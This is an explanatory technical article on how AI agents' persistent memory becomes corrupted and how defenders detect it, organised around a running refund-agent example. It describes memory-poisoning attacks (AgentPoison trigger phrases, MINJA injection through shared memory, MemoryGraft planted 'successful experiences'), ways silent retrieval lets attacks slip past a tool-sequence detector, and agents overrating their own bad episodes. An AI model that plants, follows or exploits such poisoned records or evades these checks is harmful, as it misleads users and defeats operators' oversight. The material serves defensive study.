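# Detecting corrupted agent memory from outcomes and from consistency between records

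## How agent memory goes wrong and which signals can reveal it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, made up of records such as facts, notes, summaries and accounts of past task runs, which they read again when a similar task comes up. A record is corrupted if it is false, misleading or harmful to act on, whatever its origin. A single corrupted record can spoil many tasks long after the session that produced it. Some defences look for signs of an attack in a record's wording or origin. A defender can also check whether the record agrees with its source and with other records, and what happens when the agent uses it.

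An error does more harm in some kinds of memory than in others. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) separate factual memory (preferences, policies, domain knowledge), experience memory (past actions and their results) and procedural memory (step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows). They rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it governs execution directly. They also describe how records enter memory. Sometimes a user or a document explicitly tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores those words. In other cases the model itself decides what to store, and can get it wrong without outside interference. It may be following a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, condensing a conversation that has grown too long to read at once, or turning a finished task into a reusable skill.

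### From one wrong note to a precedent

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, gives a compact form of the loop between reading and writing. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, with $M_0$ empty. When the request $x_t$ arrives, the agent reads from the memory that the previous session left:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the retrieval mechanism and $c_t$ is the retrieved set, the few records that the agent fetches for this task. The agent then works, and its actions, the tool results and its replies go into the trajectory $\tau_t$. When the session ends, the agent writes:

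$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The operator $U$ covers any extraction, merging or rewriting that the memory system performs. Since $\tau_t$ contains whatever the agent did based on $c_t$, an error in the retrieved set can return to memory as the agent's own experience. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes a version in which the agent appends a request and the reasoning it used to memory only if the task counts as successful. The agent then imitates that reasoning on later requests that look similar.

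*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case built to represent an ordinary summarising error. A customer-support agent keeps a summary of an order with a 30-day refund window, but wrongly changes the figure to 45 days when it updates the summary. When asked about the order later, it answers 45 days. The researchers followed the logged dependencies forward from the bad update and found 21 items that might depend on it, including five memory records and four final answers.

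Suppose a customer then asks for a refund on day 40. The agent retrieves the 45-day note and approves the refund. The customer thanks it, and the agent closes the session as a success. It then stores a precedent recording that it granted a refund on day 40, within the limit. When another customer writes in on day 42, the agent retrieves both the note and the precedent. The precedent looks like independent support for the note, but it is based entirely on it. A later summarising pass may turn the two into a general rule, and deleting the original note would then leave the rule and the precedent in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same process, in which a faulty inferred rule influences later task runs and the agent stores the rule again from those runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) documents such propagation in a driving agent.

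A model's tendency to follow a false record depends partly on what it already knows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, using 36 facts from Wikidata, a public database. When every retrieved record gave the same false answer, the model copied it with probability 0.711 for the third of the facts it knew least well and 0.411 for the third it knew best. These figures will not carry over exactly to deployed agents, which usually fetch the records most similar to the current query, because the agents in the study drew records at random. The pattern still suggests that the refund agent is at greater risk, since a model has little or no prior knowledge of a company's private refund limit to check its notes against.

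### Adversarial and benign contamination

Adversarial contamination, also called memory poisoning, occurs when someone deliberately causes an agent to store corrupted records. Three attacks recur in the research. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups them by the access the attacker needs.

- AgentPoison requires the most. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assume an attacker who can insert a few records directly into the store. The result is a set of harmful worked examples that the agent retrieves when a request contains a chosen trigger phrase, while other requests go on as normal.
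- MINJA needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. In the attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, present, the agent writes the false record itself: a plausible request paired with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient or product.
- MemoryGraft, the attack of Srivastava and He, works through documents that the agent reads, such as the README file of a software project. It leaves a false "successful experience" that needs no trigger. It does assume an agent that runs code it finds in such files.

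Benign contamination happens without anyone intending it. *HaluMem* (2025) tests memory systems one operation at a time and finds persistent weaknesses in how they extract and update records. Facts also go out of date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) pairs revoked policies with the current rules that forbid the same action, and one memory manager advertised as removing outdated records overwrote the old policy in only some of the scenarios. An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a task that forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again with the same forbidden certificates.

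The 45-day note could be the result of an attack or an accident. A customer might have asserted the figure in a chat so that the agent would file it as fact, a summariser might have introduced an error, or the limit might really have been 45 days until last spring. The stored sentence can be identical in each case, and the agent gives the wrong refund regardless. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests deliberate injection, biased user feedback and noisy tool results together, and the repair method of Wang and colleagues treats poisoned, outdated, misattributed and drifted records alike, without using a label for the type. Intent matters when the operator decides whether to block an account or fix a summariser.

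### What a defender can read

A defender has four signals to work with: the record's text, its provenance, its consistency with other material, and the outcomes of using it.

Content screening uses a filter, a classifier or a language model to judge a record by its text alone. It could catch a crude planted record, such as an order to ignore the policy and approve every refund. But a record such as "The refund window is 45 days" contains nothing suspicious, even if it is false. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives the example of a planted claim about how many Spotify playlists a user has. Only the number is wrong, so a filter would need the correct number to detect the error.

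Provenance is information on who or what wrote a record, when, and from which earlier material. If the 45-day figure came from a customer's message, provenance shows that, and the agent can require confirmation from the policy page before it pays. The drifted summary is harder to catch because the agent wrote it from a correct earlier record, so its source looks trustworthy. The outdated rule looks even more trustworthy because the policy team wrote it, and a date helps only if someone also recorded the replacement. MINJA exploits a similar gap by getting the agent to write the record itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on self-written stores, marking where records came from changed the result only when the mark correlated with truth. Authority is also separate from accuracy. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when low-authority memory overrides a stronger source, even if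 the remembered content is right. Provenance is still useful for finding the material a defender needs to check the record.

A consistency check compares a record with its source, with other records, or with the reasoning that other records lead to. The 45-day note fails immediately when compared with the earlier summary or the current policy page, whether a customer planted it, a summariser garbled it or the rule changed. Comparing records with each other is a weaker check. If one record gives 30 days and another gives 45, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Once a few precedents repeat the false figure, it is in the majority. Xie and colleagues include this problem in their benchmark as consensus bias, where several sources endorse the same flawed advice and the agent takes their agreement as a sign of reliability.

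The check also needs something to compare with. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) tests agents that manage their own working memory by altering stored entries partway through tasks that had otherwise succeeded. An agent whose plan was altered at the very start had gathered no evidence against the false plan and followed it to the end. The agent sometimes noticed a false entry while the conversation history remained, but it never recovered from an altered fact after clearing that history.

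Comparing the content of records cannot reveal some errors. Suppose the correct limit for members is 45 days, and the agent applies it to a customer who is not a member. The text is harmless, the source is sound and the policy page confirms the figure. *MemSecBench* classes this as a scope failure, because the agent applied a correct rule outside the conditions where it holds.

The last signal is the outcome: a test result, a user correction, a reward, an error or a harmful action. In the refund example, a defender may learn of the error when the finance department reverses the refund, regardless of how the note looked. But the customer on day 40 was delighted, so an agent that learns from thanks would be rewarded for the error. Xie and colleagues simulate this pressure with users who praise risky shortcuts and mark down safe answers that have some drawback for them. Small losses may also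 go unnoticed. In a shopping case that Wang and colleagues constructed, a false stored price led the agent to recommend a shop at 66.95 dollars when another charged 63.99, a difference few buyers would discover. Judgments of the outcome can also be wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites studies in which evaluator errors produced spurious memories and in which agents that assigned their own rewards overrated bad episodes, then reused them.

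A bad outcome shows that a task went wrong, but not which memory record was responsible. To find the record, a defender can replay the task with the memory changed and see whether the result changes. Paired runs can expose influence that someone reading the memory would not suspect. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions that differed only in whether the first participant was hostile or constructive. Summaries of the hostile discussions scored below a toxicity classifier's usual threshold, yet agents that read them wrote more toxic replies than agents in the matched constructive discussions.

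Consistency checks and outcomes can reveal corrupted memory whether or not anyone knows who might be attacking. Content screening depends on assumptions about what bad text looks like, and provenance rules depend on a ranking of writers, so an honest mistake by a trusted writer passes both. A note that conflicts with the policy page, or a refund that finance has to reverse, is a sign of trouble whoever caused it. However, consistency checks need enough sound records for comparison, and outcome checks need someone who can tell a bad result from a good one. A capable attacker can undermine the first by planting several false records that agree, and the second by labeling a harmful procedure as a success.

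### Before, during and after use

Prevention happens when the agent writes to memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), for example, admits a new fact only if it passes a self-consistency test. In the refund case, prevention would mean comparing the new summary with the old one before saving it. Because the new record hasn't been used yet, it has no outcomes to check, so prevention has to rely on the other signals.

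Detection during use happens between retrieval and action. The agent has retrieved the 45-day note but has not yet acted on it, so an alarm can still stop the payment. Because a customer is waiting, the check must be fast enough to run on every request. Lin and colleagues describe one such defence, A-MemGuard, which compares the lines of reasoning that related records lead to and treats disagreement as a warning.

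Diagnosis after a failure begins when finance rejects the refund. It can use all four signals, and there is time for replay, but the money has already been paid out. *MemAudit* (2026) works at this stage, searching both for the records that caused the failure and for records that fit badly with the rest. Repair is a separate task. Wang and colleagues take the list of faulty records as given and work out which later conclusions, actions and records depend on them.

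### The measures

Take a store of 1,000 records, 20 of them corrupted, and a detector that flags 30 records, 15 of them rightly.

| Measure | Definition | Worked value |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination ratio | Share of records in the store that are corrupted | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really are corrupted | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Recall | Share of corrupted items that the detector flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
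| False-positive rate | Share of sound records or sessions that the detector wrongly flags | 15 of 980, or about 1.5% |
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | 12 of 30 tasks, or 40% |
| Leave-one-out score | Change in the result when one record is removed and the task is replayed | Task score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, or +0.3 |

Precision falls as corruption becomes rarer. With the same recall and false-positive rate, if only two of the thousand records were corrupted, about nine flags in ten would be wrong. *ConsistencyGate* uses "precision" differently, to mean the share of facts admitted to memory that are correct. Its precision of 0.659 on one set of conversations means that 34.1% of the stored facts were false.

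A low contamination ratio can also mislead, because the agent acts on the records it retrieves, not the whole store. The agents that Dong and colleagues attacked retrieved three to five records per request. Three corrupted records in a store of 1,000 are only 0.3% of the memory, but they can be all that the agent retrieves for a request about refunds.

Attack success rates need the closest reading because researchers define them differently. Dong and colleagues separate injection success, whether the false record gets into memory (98.2% on average), from attack success, whether it later produces the intended reasoning (76.8%). They also report utility drop, the loss of performance on requests the attack does not target. Chen and colleagues report an average attack success rate above 80% for AgentPoison in their abstract, while their introduction gives 82% for retrieving the planted record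 and 63% for the attack from end to end. Xie and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of answers that show a risky behaviour, including runs where biased feedback contributes to that behaviour.

The leave-one-out score has a scaled version too. In adapting MemAudit for comparison, Wang and colleagues divide the improvement after deleting record $m$ by the largest improvement possible:

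$$\text{influence}(m) = \frac{\max(0,\; S_{-m} - S_{\text{orig}})}{1 - S_{\text{orig}}}$$

$S_{\text{orig}}$ is the score of the failed run and $S_{-m}$ is the score without the record, both out of 1. The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 in the table gives an influence of 0.5. If the precedent alone is enough for the agent to approve the refund, deleting the 45-day note doesn't change the score, so the note gets an influence of zero even though it was the original source of the error.

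## What to log before anything goes wrong

To compute a leave-one-out score, an investigator needs the memory as it stood when the task ran. If the agent has since rewritten its notes and nobody kept the old versions, no one can repeat the run fairly. Other checks need similar records, so the operator has to start keeping them before there is any sign of trouble. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that without provenance recorded at the time of an action, auditors can only guess which retrieved record caused the action.

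The best place to keep the log is the harness, the code that runs between calls to the model. It assembles the prompt, runs the tools, and reads and writes memory. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the harness itself should write every entry to a store the agent cannot modify, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong.

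### The logging list

The table uses the refund agent that stored a 45-day limit in place of the correct 30 days.

| What to log | In the refund case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record identity and version | Order summary, version 2 | Comparing a record with its earlier form: the change from 30 to 45 leaves no trace |
| Write time and source | The agent's summariser, at 14:02, from version 1 | Comparing a record with its source, and telling an outdated rule from a false one |
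| Retrieved set at each step | The 45-day note and the day-40 precedent | Scoring records by results: nobody knows which records to credit or blame |
| Text shown to the model | The exact lines in the prompt | Replay: the second run may start from a different prompt |
| Action | Refund approved, with order number and amount | Connecting a record to the harm |
| Outcome signal and its delay | Finance reverses the refund 12 days later | Scoring by results: the customer's thanks stand as the final verdict |
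| Store snapshot | The whole memory just before the refund | Replay with one record removed, since the store has changed |

Logging each version as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes, takes little space. In the format that Shah and Kathrotia propose, the entry for a memory update holds the identifiers and hashes of its inputs and outputs. For the order summary, the 30-day version would be the input and the 45-day version the output. An investigator could then compare the two, provided the text of both versions still exists. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match.

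The harness also has to supply the source label. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of replayed agent logs in which one planted line of text made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on the origin stated in the tool's output, and tying each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem. Labels can also disappear when a memory system merges records. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model in another study they cite, merging kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on its use.

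The text shown to the model may differ from the retrieved set, because a harness often trims or summarises material to make it fit. Shah and Kathrotia report tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. Suppose the agent retrieves a policy note that reads "30 days, or 45 for members", and the harness shortens it to "45 days". The record is sound and the trimming caused the error, but an operator who logs only the retrieved set would blame the record.

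*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a retrieval log also record the query and whether each item was still valid. The paper distinguishes influence from support, because a false record can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. Even a complete log of the prompt shows only that a record could have influenced the action, so a replay is needed to find out whether it did.

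Outcomes are the easiest item to lose, because they often arrive after the session has closed. Shah and Kathrotia's format covers the run itself and has no field for a later outcome, so an operator has to add one. The finance department's reversal must include an identifier that links it to the original run, and the log needs the dates of both the refund and the reversal. Otherwise the agent immediately counts the refund as a success, and other customers may receive refunds based on that precedent before anyone corrects the score.

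The harness can save snapshots as full copies of the memory, or it can rebuild an old state from a log of every change. *Springdrift* (2026), an agent runtime, uses a log. It never modifies or deletes an entry in normal operation, and it derives the current state by replaying the operations in order. *ChronoMem* (2026) keeps such a log and also saves full snapshots, which use more storage but let it restore an earlier version without replaying the whole log.

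Restoring an agent's memory does not always restore the run, because the model server may keep a cache of text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which leftover cache from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. A snapshot therefore also needs to include the server session's identifier, or a note that the server does not reveal it.

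### What ordinary traces leave out

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, covers part of the list, and many operators already use it to trace their agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development" in spring 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that the conventions had no entry type for retrieval until version 1.40.

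Shah and Kathrotia compared three kinds of log on 240 runs, half of which contained a fault they planted. Their own format adds an entry whenever material moves between the prompt, the session history, memory and the outside world.

| Log | Faults caught | False alarms on sound runs | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
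| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the full records reduced the share of faults traced to the exact step from 98.3% to 48.3%, which is good evidence for logging where each piece of text came from. The 98.3% itself deserves less weight, because the same researchers chose both the faults and the fields meant to expose them. Their six kinds of fault also didn't include a stored fact that is simply wrong. In their list of checks, they describe verifying that a new memory is true as an open problem unless some test can settle it.

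### Logged and silent retrieval

When an agent searches its memory by calling a tool, the call appears in the tool log. In many systems, though, the surrounding software searches memory with the user's request and pastes the matches into the prompt before the model starts. The model can receive the same text this way without any tool call to log. MINJA, the attack that works through an ordinary user account, relies on this kind of retrieval.

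Experiments on email agents in 2026 tested a detector that reads only the names and order of tool calls. The agent's memory held a false rule containing an attacker's address, and a later task gave the agent a reason to send an email. The detector's main sign of an attack was a memory lookup before a send. If a logged lookup is the only way to obtain the address, every successful attack must include one. All 289 successful attacks of this kind did, including some that used shared documents instead of email. However, the runs covered only 87 distinct scenarios, and no single planned group was large enough to meet the preset target of ruling out an exception rate above 10%.

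The guarantee no longer held when the software supplied the address without logging the retrieval, although the attacks still worked. In a comparison on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the detector flagged all 39 attacks when retrieval was logged and none of the 57 when it wasn't.

Even where retrieval is logged, a lookup followed by a send does not prove malice, although the attack requires that sequence. An agent that looks up a project deadline and then emails the team produces the same log as one that looks up an attacker's address and emails the attacker. The same experiments included 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which the agent had only legitimate facts in memory and had to send a status email. The detector flagged exactly the sessions in which a lookup came before a send. Its false-positive rate was 24.7% when lookups were optional and 57.6% when the instructions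 required them.

The detector initially looked much better because it was compared against failed attacks. A rule based on the sequence alone caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of 601 failed ones. Failed attacks are a poor substitute for normal use because the agent often stops before it looks anything up or sends anything.

The latest version of the study withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. In a further test on 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, the recipient check flagged every one. Requiring both the detector and the recipient check to flag an email still flagged 58, or 45%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

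The false-positive rate also depends on how the agent searches its memory. GPT-4.1 sent its emails without looking anything up when it had to request each fact by its exact name. With a tool that searched by meaning, it looked something up before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions. An operator who changes the memory interface therefore can't assume the false-positive rate will stay the same.

An operator can make silent retrieval visible by routing it through a logged tool. The harness can also log each set of records it puts into a prompt, as Shah and Kathrotia propose, without changing how the agent works. Either change preserves the retrieved set that later checks need. An investigator can then use the record's identifier to compare the false rule with its source, or to remove the record and replay the task. The operator still has to judge whether the record is false.

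The log entry for a memory lookup should include the text returned as well as the lookup itself. In one set of 108 runs, the false rule was in the prompt but not in memory. The agent looked up a stored value in 15 of those runs, and a log of tool names alone would not distinguish them. Ten of the lookups returned only unrelated facts, and four were for entries that did not exist. In the remaining run, the agent read back the attacker's address, which it had saved itself.

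Memory writes need to be logged in the same detail. Some of the silent attacks left a trace because the agent saved something to memory before sending. The original logs did not include what it had saved, so the researcher repeated the runs with the contents logged. In all 37 successful attacks where the agent saved before sending, it had stored the attacker's material. The save alone did not prove an attack, since 22 of 33 harmless sends also came after one.

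### When the agent clears its own history

An agent can also lose the evidence it would need to check its own notes. The agents in *Don't Lose the Thread* keep a plan and a list of verified facts in working memory. When the conversation becomes cluttered, they can call a tool that clears it and restarts the task with the original question, the plan and the facts. When the researchers altered stored facts, the agents often noticed the change before a reset but never recovered after one.

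Before a reset, the search results behind a fact were still in the conversation and could contradict the altered version. The reset deleted them, so further reasoning could not expose the error. The experiment's results are observations without counts, so operators cannot use them to estimate how often agents catch an error while the evidence is still there.

Their trained agents rarely reset, averaging about one reset for every five runs. But failed runs reset roughly twice as often as successful ones, probably because difficult tasks produce more clutter. So failed runs, which most need investigation, are also more likely to have lost their evidence.

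The researchers suggest giving each fact a pointer to the evidence that established it, so the agent can fetch the evidence again after a reset. For the refund agent, the 45-day summary would point to the 30-day version it replaced. A pointer to a live web page is less reliable because the page may change, so the log should keep the text the agent read.

### Storage, privacy and retention

The log entries take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per entry, or about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Most entries took between 12 and 22 microseconds to write, while entries for a shortened conversation took about 82. Checks that call a model take much longer.

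Logging the full text takes more storage, and screenshots can increase the log of a thousand transfers from half a megabyte to several hundred megabytes or more. An operator can reduce this by storing each version of a record once and having later entries refer to that copy. Snapshots can likewise be stored as lists of the versions in memory at the time.

Privacy is harder to manage because a log detailed enough to trace a bad refund also contains customers' messages and orders. Shah and Kathrotia recommend hashing identifiers with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can compute the hashes, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Investigators need access to that store, but the agent should not be able to change it. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, few of the systems they surveyed report traces that would reveal tampering.

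Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the conversation behind a memory for as long as the memory exists. This conflicts with any promise to delete conversations after a fixed period, since an agent may use a note for years. If the operator deletes the text and keeps only its hash, an investigator can still confirm that a surviving copy is genuine. But the investigator can't recover "30 days" from the hash, and so can't compare it with the 45-day note to find the error. An operator who must delete the source could first recheck the note against the current policy page, or delete the note too.

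## Checking records against their source and against each other

The refund agent can compare a new record with its source before saving it, and can later compare it with the other records it retrieves for the same task.

### At writing: does the source support the record?

*ConsistencyGate* places a filter between the part of the agent that extracts facts and the memory store. The filter takes a candidate fact $m$ and a passage of context $c$ and gives both to a language model $K$ times. Each time, the model returns a score $s_k$ for how strongly the passage supports the fact: 0 if the passage contradicts it or gives it no support, 0.5 if the support is partial or unclear, and 1 if it is full. The filter then averages the scores:

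$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

It adds the fact to memory if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$. The researchers recommend five scores and a threshold of 0.7. If the five scores for the 45-day summary were 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, the average would be 0.06 and the summary would not be added.

The score measures how well the source supports a record, not whether the record is true. If a customer writes "I have 45 days to return this" and the agent extracts the 45-day limit, the message fully supports the record, so the filter admits it even if the customer is wrong. The filter would also admit an outdated rule from an old policy page. The researchers warn that people may mistake filtered memory for verified fact.

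Having the model score each fact more times helps only a little. On the synthetic test set, going from one score per fact to ten cut the share of false facts in memory from 6.89% to 5.57% with Qwen2.5-32B, while the time per fact rose from 75 to 683 milliseconds. Averaging reduces random variation between scores, but a model that misreads a passage will probably misread it every time. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 helped more, cutting the share of false facts from 6.89% to 1.19% with Qwen and from 14.3% to 0.30% with Llama 4 Scout.

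The researchers tested the filter on three sets of facts. LoCoMo-Contam comes from 10 long conversations, and MSC-Contam comes from 20 shorter ones between speakers with assigned personas. MemContam is synthetic. The table gives the results with Qwen. Its last column is calculated from the published rates and the set sizes.

| Test set | False facts in memory, unfiltered | False facts in memory, filtered | Correct facts admitted | False facts admitted |
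|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | 50% | 34.1% | 58% | 15 of 50 |
| MSC-Contam | 50% | 36.7% | 93% | 22 of 41 |
| MemContam | 50% | 1.2% | 100% | about 12 of 1,000 |

The filter found real errors, since rejecting facts at random left the share of false facts between 47% and 50%. But on MSC-Contam it let through more than half of the false facts. Other models did better on LoCoMo-Contam, where the share of false facts fell to 18.9% with Gemma 4 31B and 19.0% with Llama 3.3 70B.

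The paper is unclear about which threshold produced the 34.1%. The main results attribute it to the fixed threshold of 0.7. But the appendix lists it alongside results from an adaptive threshold that rises as memory fills, and the sample decisions there use 0.80.

#### The planted half

The starting figure is 50% because the researchers added a false version of every correct fact with one detail changed, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. This makes the three test sets comparable, but few real memory stores would be half false.

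At a lower contamination ratio, the filter can reject many more correct facts than false ones. If 20 of 1,000 candidate facts were false, a filter with the LoCoMo-Contam rates would stop 14 of them and admit 6, cutting the contamination ratio from 2% to about 1%. It would also reject about 412 of the 980 correct facts, or 29 for every false one it stopped. With the MSC-Contam rates, it would stop only 9 false facts but would also reject fewer correct ones, about 72.

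Losing correct facts doesn't always make an agent's answers much worse. On the original LoCoMo conversations, with nothing planted, the agent's question-answering score was 0.267 with the filter and 0.271 without it. The agent may not have needed many of the rejected facts, or may have had the same information in other records.

#### The pre-seeded facts

In the two conversation tests, the researchers put the correct facts directly into memory before presenting either version to the filter. The filter then retrieved context from memory and compared each version with it. The agent therefore always had access to the correct answer, whatever the filter did, and question-answering scores barely changed, so the researchers treat the share of false facts as the main result.

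Because memory was pre-seeded, these tests also didn't require the filter to compare records with their source. It could reject "Germany" because memory already contained "Sweden". When a user states a new fact, memory has no such record, so a filter that checked only memory would find no support for the statement and reject it, whether or not it was true. An agent that needs to learn new facts has to give the filter the original message or document.

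On LoCoMo-Contam, the filter rejected 42% of the correct facts even when they were in memory. For example, "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" scored 0 because the relevant record was a longer sentence mainly about something else. The model is instructed to require direct support, so the filter tends to reject facts that a conversation only implies.

Some of the cases where the filter admitted a false record may be less serious than they look. For example, it admitted "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together", which the test counted as false. The planted error was in the date, which the extracted sentence didn't include.

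#### Why 1.2% is an upper bound

MemContam consists of facts about five short, unambiguous passages, including a recipe and a library record. Some of its false facts are crude, made by replacing a name such as "MIT" with "Another" or, as a fallback, by adding the words "which is incorrect". The model that judged the facts also came from the same family as the one that generated the test set. The researchers therefore treat the result as an upper bound on how well the filter can work, and the conversation tests as the guide to real use.

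A faster version of the filter prompts the model with a single yes-or-no question and uses the probability the model gives to "yes". It takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per fact, compared with about 260 to 363 for the five-score version. It did at least as well as that version on the synthetic passages but worse on the conversations, where 40.0% of the facts in memory were false with Qwen. The researchers recommend it only for clean, structured sources such as documents and tool results, which they also consider the best use for the filter as a whole.

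### Records that are harmless until the agent combines them

A check at write time is applied to each record before anyone knows which task will use it. Suppose one note says that orders from the app follow the partner schedule, and a note written a week later says that the partner schedule allows 45 days. Neither note on its own contradicts the 30-day refund policy. But when a customer asks for a refund on an app order on day 42, the agent retrieves both notes and pays the refund.

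Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 cases to measure how often defences miss attacks like this. They divide the cases into three levels:

- **Level 1:** a single record is openly harmful, such as one that replaces a correct address with an attacker's.
- **Level 2:** several records are plausible on their own and cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together.
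- **Level 3:** a dormant record has no effect until an ordinary situation, such as preparing a monthly report, makes it relevant.

The team ran the cases on ten models and three kinds of memory store, and the agent retrieved three records for each request. The main measure is the share of final answers that match what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
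| None | Admits everything | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Write-time consistency check | Compares new records with trusted ones | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Model as judge | Qwen3-8B decides whether a record is safe to store | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Memory sanitisation | Strips suspicious wording, then scores the rest | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% |
| PromptGuard | A classifier for injected instructions | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 27.65% |
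| Novelty filter | Rejects records unlike existing memory | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
| Source reweighting | Ranks records from less trusted sources lower at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
| Combination | Consistency check, novelty filter and source reweighting | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

The consistency check cut successful attacks by about 89% at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. Gao and colleagues describe levels 2 and 3, the harder two, as structural blind spots of checks made when records are written, but the consistency check still cut successful attacks by more than half at both.

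Source reweighting, by contrast, hardly affects level 1 but cuts level 2 by two-thirds. A level 2 attack usually needs all of its records in the retrieved set, so pushing one out of the top three can stop it. Across the write-time defences, in 38.59% of level 2 cases the records entered memory but the agent did not retrieve them all together. When it did, they contributed to the attacker's answer in 83.6% of cases.

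The team also tested how the records combine by removing them from the retrieved set. Let $\Delta_i$ be the fall in the match with the attacker's answer when record $i$ is missing, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the fall when both $i$ and $j$ are missing. The interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

$\Omega$ is positive when the attack needs both records, because removing either one stops it and the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. It is negative when either record is sufficient alone, because removing just one changes nothing. At level 2, $\Omega$ averaged +0.176, which is consistent with attacks that need both records. Removing the records together turned 88.9% of the attacker's answers into correct ones.

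#### What this consistency check compares

The consistency check in *MemPoison* is much simpler than the filter in *ConsistencyGate* and uses no language model. It compares a new record $x$ with a trusted record $m$ and calculates a risk:

$$r(x,m) = \min\bigl(1,\; 0.45\,a + 0.35\,s + 0.20\,u\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in wording, $s$ marks a mismatch in an item such as an email address or web domain, and $u$ marks words such as "update" or "replace". The check rejects the record if its risk against any trusted record is above 0.58.

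This formula works better on false addresses than on false numbers. "The refund window is 45 days" contains no update word, so unless the check treats a number of days like an address, the risk can't exceed 0.45 and the check accepts the false record. But a genuine announcement that 45 days will replace 30 could fail the check. If its wording overlaps 90% with the old rule, its risk is $0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.20 = 0.605$. The 20.09% in the table therefore measures only this formula on these cases, and a check based on meaning could do better or worse.

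The table also omits the harm done by rejecting genuine updates. Accuracy without an attack stayed between 93% and 94.4% for every defence listed. But the consistency check and the novelty filter let the trusted background into memory without checking it, so these figures do not show how those two defences treat legitimate changes. As a control, the team rejected every new record. This cut attack success to 3.70%, but the agent answered only 2.20% of the questions that depended on a legitimate update.

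### At retrieval: do the records lead to the same conclusion?

At retrieval the task is known, so the agent can compare what different records would lead it to do. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, use this comparison to filter the retrieved set:

1. The agent retrieves $K$ records for the request. The main tests use four.
2. For each record separately, a language model works out what response the record suggests. It condenses the reasoning into a path, a chain of entities and the relations between them.
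3. The defence gives each path $\hat{\rho}_i$ a divergence score $s_i = \mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}(\hat{\rho}_i, \hat{P})$, which measures how far it departs from the whole set of paths $\hat{P}$.
4. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the defence removes the record from the retrieved set.
5. It saves the rejected path in a separate store of lessons.
6. The agent drafts a plan from the remaining records and searches the lessons for similar paths. If it finds any, it revises the plan before acting.

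In the refund case, suppose the agent retrieves the 45-day note and three past refusals for orders older than 30 days. The reasoning paths from the refusals end in "decline", but the path from the note ends in "approve", so the defence drops the note and saves its path as a lesson. If a later plan relies on the same reasoning, the lesson prompts the agent to reconsider. But if false precedents outnumber the refusals, the same procedure removes the sound records and saves their reasoning as a mistake.

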